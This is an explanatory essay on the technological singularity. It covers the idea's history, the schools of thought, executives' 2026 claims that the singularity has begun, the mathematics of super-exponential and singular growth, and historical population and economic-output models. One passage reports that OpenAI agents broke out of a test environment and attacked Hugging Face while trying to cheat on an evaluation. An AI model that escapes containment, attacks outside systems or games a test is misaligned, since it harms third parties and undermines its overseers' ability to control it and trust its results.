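# The technological singularity, and whether scaling language models leads to it

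## What the technological singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which superhuman intelligence drives change so fast that people can no longer reliably predict or adapt to it. Superhuman intelligence means ability well beyond that of the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman only in a narrow sense, because it can do nothing else. Most people who write about the singularity expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, though a few have hoped that improved human brains would. By 2026, the heads of some AI companies were saying it had already started.

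The definition combines four ideas: change speeds up, something smarter than people causes it, forecasts fail, and institutions cannot keep up. Someone who says the singularity is near may have only one of these in mind. Different writers contributed these ideas over about fifty years, and they did not all mean the same thing.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word first appears in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found computer science and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a long memorial article, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence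 in a survey of von Neumann's whole career. He put no quotation marks around the phrase, so it may be his own wording, and the sentence is about technology in general, with no mention of thinking machines.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the machines. He gave talks on artificial intelligence in 1962 and 1963 and finished a first draft of a paper in April 1963, according to the note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, opened by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made it famous takes only a few steps:

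1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

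Such a machine would by definition design machines better than human engineers can, because the definition covers everything a mind can do. The explosion does not follow as easily. Even a machine that designs better than any human could find each improvement harder than the last, and progress would then continue but slow down. The argument does not settle which would happen, though researchers have since tried to estimate it. It also leaves open how long each round of improvement would take, and the explosion would be slow if every generation of machines needed a new chip factory.

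The quotation collection organism.earth leaves out Good's condition about docility but includes his forecast. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The phrase "technological singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints part of a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using it on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in *Omni* magazine, from January 1983, as his first attempt at the subject in print. In it he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the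 center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later he set the idea out at length for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

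- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, which had improved very steadily for decades. On that basis, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

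He expected great speed because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design through the survival of animals that have it. People can simulate outcomes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would make another similar jump, and could go on to create still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. The analogy shows that a new way of solving problems has sped up progress once before, but not how large the next jump would be.

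Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) less powerful than the brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no runaway progress. For Vinge, as for Good, runaway progress therefore depends on whether machines can take over the design of machines. He did not think governments could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that if one government banned it, someone else would make it.

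Vinge knew of von Neumann's remark but thought it was about ordinary progress. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be more new technology than people could properly absorb. The usual definition follows Vinge in treating superhuman intelligence as essential.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the term to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises his prediction as human-level AI around 2029, followed by further acceleration until humans and computers essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil draws these dates from long-term historical trends in technological progress. The merger distinguishes his account from Good's, in which machines leave human intelligence behind.

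### Three claims under one name

By 2007 people were conflating these versions, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and identified in each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its stronger claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones (growth by a constant percentage), so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

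Yudkowsky puts Vinge in the event horizon school. This school holds that humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. The strong version of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would need to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

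The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, argues that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence will surge far past the human level before it reaches any physical limit. A nuclear chain reaction grows under the same condition, when each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average.

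Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Anyone who extends it past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable, which contradicts the strong event horizon claim. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace after machines take it over, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

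Even the milder versions can come true separately. Computer hardware, for example, showed acceleration alone between the 1960s and the early 1990s. Its power multiplied steadily enough for Vinge to base a forecast on the trend, and human engineers directed the work throughout.

For unpredictability by itself, imagine that a laboratory builds one machine far smarter than any person, and that neither the machine nor anyone else can find a way to improve on it. There would be no loop, and the general pace of invention might hardly change, yet nobody could say what the machine would come up with next. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a miniature of this: to know where it would move, Yudkowsky observed, you would have to play at its level. (A much weaker player could still have predicted that Deep Blue would win, which is one reason to doubt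 the word "absolutely".)

An intelligence explosion could also happen while the world outside AI laboratories goes on as before. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) raised the possibility that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and governments have to build expertise. During that delay, a forecaster could predict next year's schools and supermarkets about as well as before. An explosion could also follow decades of stagnation, rather than a long period of accelerating progress, if one discovery let AI systems start improving themselves.

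Yudkowsky's labels fit the ideas better than they fit Vinge, who combines all three in his 1993 essay. He uses a steady hardware curve to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence and Good's loop to explain the speed of what follows, and he concludes that the future beyond that point is unknowable. These ideas are consistent because he follows the curve only until superhuman intelligence arrives. In an interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints, he said that the fundamental reason for the singularity is the creation of something smarter than humans, and that unknowability is a consequence.

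### What the borrowed word leaves out

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T, and has no value at T. Von Neumann's "essential singularity" is also a technical term, for a point near which a function of complex numbers takes almost every possible value, however small the region around it. He knew the term well, but it is unclear from Ulam's sentence whether either man meant it as more than a figure of speech.

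Vinge took his metaphor from physics. When a large enough star collapses, it forms a black hole, and the boundary past which not even light escapes is the event horizon. The singularity is the point of extreme density at the centre. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict would "break down" there. Strictly, the opaque wall that Vinge's fellow novelists ran into resembles the horizon more than the singularity. Elon University quotes Vinge as saying he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

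The mathematical picture is too strong. In the formula, a quantity becomes infinite on a definite date, but Good and Vinge's arguments required only that change become much faster than people can handle. It is also unclear what quantity to plot, since technology as a whole has no agreed unit.

The physical analogy is also misleading because nothing that crosses an event horizon can send a signal back, whereas people would live through a technological singularity and observe it. They would lose only the ability to predict what was coming. An event horizon also has a definite location, while the limit of forecasting depends on who is forecasting and what they are trying to forecast, and it moves later as time passes. Neither analogy covers minds or whether people could adapt.

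### Language models, training and agents

When people in the 2020s argue about a singularity, they nearly always have language models in mind, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. After "water boils at a hundred", a decent model gives "degrees" a high probability and "elephants" a very low one.

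Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the network on a stretch of real text, compares the network's probabilities with the word that followed, and slightly adjusts each parameter to make that word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. The network picks up whatever regularities help it predict, without anyone writing rules of grammar or facts of chemistry into it.

Developers then train the model further, using examples of good answers to instructions and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as math problems with answers that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Developers can also use compute after training, for instance by letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Scaling means improving models by using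 more compute and data at any of these stages.

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that acts on what the model writes. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code, and the program carries it out and returns the result as new text. This repeats until the task is finished. Agents are directly relevant to Good's argument because an AI system is itself software, and building a better one consists largely of writing code and running experiments, which an agent can attempt. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. This process may speed up, stay steady or fade, and it is an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up.

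### Claims that it has already begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set the tone for the recent wave of claims with his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). It began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that things were so far much less weird than one might expect. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which would be an early round of Good's loop. Quiroz-Gutierrez emphasized Altman's gradualism, in which new abilities become routine one after another while people remain in charge and daily life seems normal.

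On either reading, Altman used Vinge's imagery but not the idea behind it. The event horizon school expects a future stranger than science fiction that nobody can foresee, while Altman described one that arrives gradually and feels fairly ordinary. His essay is closest to the accelerating change school, with some feedback from AI into AI research. In July 2026 he went further and said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

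Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI company xAI, had already said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", LaPresse (2026) reported. He explained it as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. He too compared it to an event horizon, by which he meant a point of no return. This differs from a limit on foresight, because people may be able to foresee the results of a change they cannot reverse. Musk's version therefore rests on acceleration and irreversibility, along with a claim about superhuman intelligence that would need separate evidence.

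He was inconsistent about how far along the singularity was. At the end of the same month, according to Fortune (2026), he described the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "just the very early stages of the singularity". According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas, would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. That record is a good reason to discount his forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a given definition of the singularity now applies.

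In August 2026, Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is the same idea as the intelligence explosion. It also reported that AI research was only partly automated, since humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said we were in the "foothills" of the singularity, which is more defensible under this definition than saying it had already arrived.

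Objectors have also used other definitions of the singularity. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the AI had not begun to set its own goals or sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. That kind of independence is not a core claim of any of Yudkowsky's schools. Good hoped the machine would be docile, and the explosion he described could happen in full without AI ever setting its own goals.

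The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had said what they meant. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tested their claim against several definitions, and it failed each time. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with them, and can still predict some of the future. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current systems could do no more than two.

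This last test is his most telling, because an AI must surpass humans at every intellectual activity to meet Good's definition, so one clear shortfall is enough to rule it out. Marcus also cited employers who were rehiring after replacing staff with AI. That counts against the promise of imminent abundance, but it is much weaker evidence against Altman's gradual version, in which AI can improve quickly for years before the effect appears in payrolls.

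## Exponential growth, faster growth and growth to infinity

People who expect a singularity often call the change they have in mind "exponential", as Musk did. But an exponential never reaches infinity, and its percentage growth rate never rises. It therefore falls short both of a mathematical singularity and of the strongest versions of Good's runaway loop. One equation, which economists use for processes that feed on themselves, produces all of these kinds of growth:

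dA/dt = kA^p

A is the amount of whatever is growing, such as a population, a stock of knowledge or the ability of an AI system, and dA/dt is its current rate of growth. The constant k sets the overall pace. The power p sets how strongly the growth rate depends on A's current size, so when A doubles, growth becomes 2^p times as fast.

If p is negative, growth slows down as A rises. If p is 0, A rises in a straight line. If p is 1/2, doubling A makes it grow about 1.4 times as fast, so the curve bends upwards, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises. Growth is then super-exponential, which means that it eventually overtakes every exponential. In this equation it is also singular, because A reaches infinity in a finite time.

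For example, if p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), whose graph is a hyperbola. The table compares this curve with the curves for lower values of p from the same start.

| Time t | p = 0 (straight line) | p = 1/2 (quadratic) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbola) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
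| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

The exponential doubles about every 0.69 units of time, so it reaches 10 at about t = 2.3 and 100 at about t = 4.6. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 0.5, the next takes 0.25, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 1, so the hyperbola doubles infinitely many times before t = 1.

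A power only slightly above 1 still produces a singularity, but later. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that a power of (n + 1)/n puts the singularity at t = n. With p = 1.1 it comes at t = 10, and with p = 1.01 at t = 100. The early part of such a curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. With p = 1.1, A is 2.9 at t = 1, compared with 2.7 for the exponential. By t = 9 it is ten billion, compared with about 8,000.

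### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. This follows from using a power of A and is not true of growth in general. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, let the speed of growth be any function f(A) of the present size and asked which functions would make A reach infinity in a finite time.

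The method is to add up the time that each small step upwards takes. A step of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value to infinity.

If this total is finite, growth is singular and t* is the date of the singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function must also stay above zero, or A would stop growing. For f(A) = A^2, starting from 1, the total is 1, as in the table. For f(A) = A, the total grows like the natural logarithm of A, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth does not reach infinity in finite time.

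If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential (specifically, doubly exponential). The time needed to reach a given value of A grows like log log A, which rises extremely slowly but has no limit, so A is finite at every date. Starting from 2, A is about 7 at t = 1, about 170 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3, and it passes 10^100 before t = 6.

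Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than a power above 1, because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes his reasoning, which is that the Internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord gives a similar argument for AI research, in which A might be the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work.

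But growth follows this rate only under narrow conditions. If the researchers duplicate some of each other's work, or new ideas become harder to find, growth is slower. Moravec also found that squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity again.

Nobody could tell these cases apart from a few months of data. Suppose that some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone who assumed the power equation would infer that the measure would become infinite. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure will be 310 times its starting value after a year and will never become infinite. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) for arbitrarily large values of A, including levels no one has observed.

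### Growth in rounds

These equations also assume that every gain contributes to further growth at once, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the howl well enough, but steps in AI development can take months or years.

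For growth in rounds, the equivalent of p = 2 is to add the square of A to A in each round. Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes a year, A passes three million after five years and soon becomes too large to write out. The smooth version would have reached infinity at the end of the first year, but here A is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each added a finite amount. This remains true if each round adds much more, or if the rounds get shorter but never go below some minimum length.

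Singular growth therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes pack infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains add up to an infinite total, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

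If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can take place before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish before a certain date and carry A past every finite level.

The Zeno condition is the hard one to meet, because rounds can shrink toward zero while their total length still grows without limit. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave this way, though it takes more than 12,000 of them to fill ten years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 1.64 years. The first series results if machines' speed rises in proportion to the number of generations, and the second if it rises with the square of that number.

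The gains, by contrast, can be tiny, and singular growth can be slow for a very long time before it reaches infinity. Ord describes a process in which round n lasts 1/n years and every round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to a number with 620 digits in little more than two years, but it never reaches infinity. He compares this with a process in which round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This second process is singular, but it takes about a hundred years to reach infinity, and after fifty years A has gained less than 70.

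Doubling times are quoted far more often than generation times, but cannot replace them here. In the add-the-square example, the fifth yearly round contains almost eleven doublings and the next will contain about twice as many, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though the growth is not singular.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect the shortest delays in software, where each round of improvement involves training a new model, and the longest in chip production, where it involves building factories. Ord gives a range from decades, for replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to seconds, for an agent that rewrites the program around its own model. The very fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. He thinks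 it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short.

### Computers that design faster computers

Ray Solomonoff worked out one of the earliest examples of a shrinking generation time in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, these AI researchers run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year. Because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a 1996 passage in which Yudkowsky gives the same halving series.

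The sum is correct, but the later doublings would have to happen absurdly fast. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about 34 hours of the four years remain. The eleventh doubling has to take 17 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. Faster thinking may shorten the design work, but someone still has to manufacture and install the new chips before the researchers get any faster. The example also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, but in practice, sustaining Moore's law has required more and more people and money.

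Solomonoff's own, more careful model tracks the size of the computer science community, counting both humans and AI systems. In it, human researchers alone halve the cost of computing every four years, and a community twice as large halves it every two. Cheaper computing allows for more AI researchers, who bring the cost down faster still. Combining these effects makes the community's growth depend on the square of its size, which is the p = 2 case again.

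The model reaches infinity sooner with a larger budget. If a year's spending, at the starting prices, would buy artificial researchers equal to the whole human community, it takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not take these dates literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he thought the most doubtful assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. For the middle budget, he claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

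In the first model in Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If the computers produce the knowledge themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity, although part of the curve "might be mistaken for exponential".

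He considered the first assumption too generous, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he kept weakening it. The singularity disappeared only when computing power grew no faster than knowledge, which left ordinary exponential growth. It returned when he let the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, because total computing power then grows with the square of knowledge. The outcome depends on how much further progress a given amount of progress produces, which has to be measured in real research.

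### The curve depends on the measure

Intelligence has no obvious unit, unlike population, which can be counted in individuals. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how much smarter one system is than another, and the shape of the growth curve depends on that decision.

Progress in chess can look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. Ignoring draws, every 400 points of advantage on the Elo scale multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, while its odds against an unchanging opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Ord points out that Elo is just the logarithm of another measure of playing strength, and that it is unclear which of the two better describes progress.

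Growth can be super-exponential on one scale and not on another, but whether it is singular depends much less on the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as accuracy. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in a thousand. At 100% it never fails, so the average time between its failures is infinite. If accuracy reaches 100% on some date, the time between failures has a singularity on that date, even though nothing remarkable happened.

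Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, made a similar argument about chess. Suppose perfect play counts as 1 and a program's skill at time t is t. Its skill rises to 1 and stops there. If someone instead measures the same skill as 1/(1 − t), it follows the hyperbola in the table and becomes infinite at t = 1. Hutter found the original scale more sensible, since perfect play is not infinitely better than play at 0.999.

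Physicists met the same problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution has a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre. Ord applies the distinction to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, so it behaves rather like a time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model never failed at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The model could still be less creative than a person, or need far more examples to learn something new.

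### A good fit for a while

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects growth to reach infinity. Sandberg listed nine meanings of "technological singularity". One was infinite progress in a finite time, which he said few people, if any, find plausible. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule it out. Some economists have gone further and rejected any model in which knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

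Sandberg seems right that a model does not need to hold forever to be useful. Most exponential models don't hold forever either, since growth eventually runs out of room. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities where they stop applying, but physicists rely on them everywhere else. The claim behind a hyperbolic model is that it fits some period of growth better than an equally simple alternative. World population, for instance, followed a hyperbola fairly well until about 1970 and then departed from it.

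Ord expects AI to face two limits, a minimum generation time and a ceiling on ability. The ceiling might come from the hardware, the training data or the kind of AI that started the process. If every round improves A by a fixed percentage, growth would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, then levels off as A nears the ceiling. A hyperbola might describe the super-exponential phase well but be useless for the phases after it.

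People living through this would care mainly about whether they could respond as fast as things changed. Suppose AI made AI research ten times as fast and never sped it up further. The growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord considers dangerous in itself. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but he still thought the possible speed-up made it one of the biggest issues in AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise forecasts a century of technological progress in ten years, which is a large but finite multiple of the present rate.

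Solomonoff's hundredfold growth is also finite. He listed the main developments of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked his readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He added that people had handled nuclear energy badly even with many years to think about it. A technological singularity in the social sense could therefore happen during ordinary exponential growth, without singular growth or infinity, if the doublings came quickly enough and what was doubling mattered outside the laboratory.

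## Whether technological change has been accelerating through history

For most of recorded history, world population grew faster than exponentially. Its percentage growth rate rose as the population rose, as with the hyperbola in the last section. Many people who expect a singularity think AI will continue this trend, so it matters what caused the acceleration and whether it is still going on.

### A forecast for November 2026

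In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in the journal *Science* that made human population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to an equation in which N is the number of people:

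dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

The best fit had k = 0.99, so population grew roughly in proportion to its own square. Solving the equation gives the population in any year t:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In other words, the formula estimates world population by dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. Time reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite.

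The equation broke with the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster's group argued that people, unlike fruit flies, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at protecting and feeding itself. The formula typically came within about 7% of population estimates. The group calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the final date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

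The economist Michael Kremer later compiled population figures for his study *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). The table compares his figures with the formula.

| Decade | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual | Population at end, formula (billions) | Population at end, actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1.08% | 1.08% | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| 1940s | 1.21% | 1.28% | 2.43 | 2.52 |
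| 1950s | 1.38% | 1.82% | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1960s | 1.60% | 2.02% | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1970s | 1.92% | 1.86% | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1980s | 2.38% | 1.81% | 5.03 | 5.33 |

The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but the formula required it to keep rising. Population had grown faster than predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, however, and that lead took decades to disappear. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that it fell below the curve only around 2000. So for about thirty years after the growth rate began to fall, anyone who compared the forecast with the total population would have thought the forecast was doing well.

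In early October 2026, five weeks before its predicted date, the formula gives a world population of about 1.7 trillion. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

The formula closely fit two thousand years of population data, but its prediction failed because parents began having fewer children as they grew richer, and the formula did not allow for this. The data also left the date uncertain, since *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with k = 1.17, matches the data reasonably well too.

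### More people, more ideas

Kremer wanted to explain why the hyperbola had worked for so long. His simplest model makes two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that the available technology limits population. If farmers find a better way to grow wheat, people have more children until income per person falls back to where it was, so the invention leads to more people and does not make them richer. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An idea costs no more to invent if a billion people use it than if a thousand do, so a larger population means more inventions for everyone. If A is the level of technology and g is research output per person, then

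(dA/dt)/A = gN

Population keeps pace with technology, so the percentage growth rate of population is also proportional to N. This gives almost exactly von Foerster's equation. If technology had improved at a constant percentage rate regardless of population, population would have grown exponentially.

Historical population figures clearly support acceleration. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Kremer found that growth rates depended strongly on population size over 37 periods since one million BC. He also estimated which power of population size best matched the growth rate. His main estimate was 1.03, close to the 1 that the simple model predicts, although other versions of the test gave values from 0.9 to 1.4.

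The oldest figures are not much better than guesses. Hanson (2000) points out that the estimates for before 10,000 BC came from a source that cited no others and had not been peer-reviewed. Kremer argued that even large proportional errors hardly change the result, because growth in the Stone Age must have been close to zero on any estimate. He also got similar results from three other sets of population estimates.

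Two things can rise together over time without one causing the other, so Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, then mainland Australia, whose people hunted and gathered, then Tasmania, which lacked even Australian tools such as the spear-thrower. Flinders Island came last, because its people had died out. This order matches the order of size, and the chance of that happening at random is 1 in 120.

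The test covers only five regions, and population may not be the only reason for the ranking, because a large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Still, the test makes it hard to believe that the pace of technological progress doesn't depend on how many people are working on it.

### World output and the year 2047

Since population growth slowed, new technology has mostly raised incomes, so economic output is now a better measure of what people can do than population is. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to 10,000 BC. At 1990 prices, it rose from $1.6 billion in that year to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is simply four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

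Roodman added random shocks to the power equation, to allow for events such as the Black Death, and ran the model thousands of times. In some runs the economy takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it still has not by AD 5000. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. When the runs started from 2019, nearly all of them reached infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. A 2026 version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), still gives 2047.

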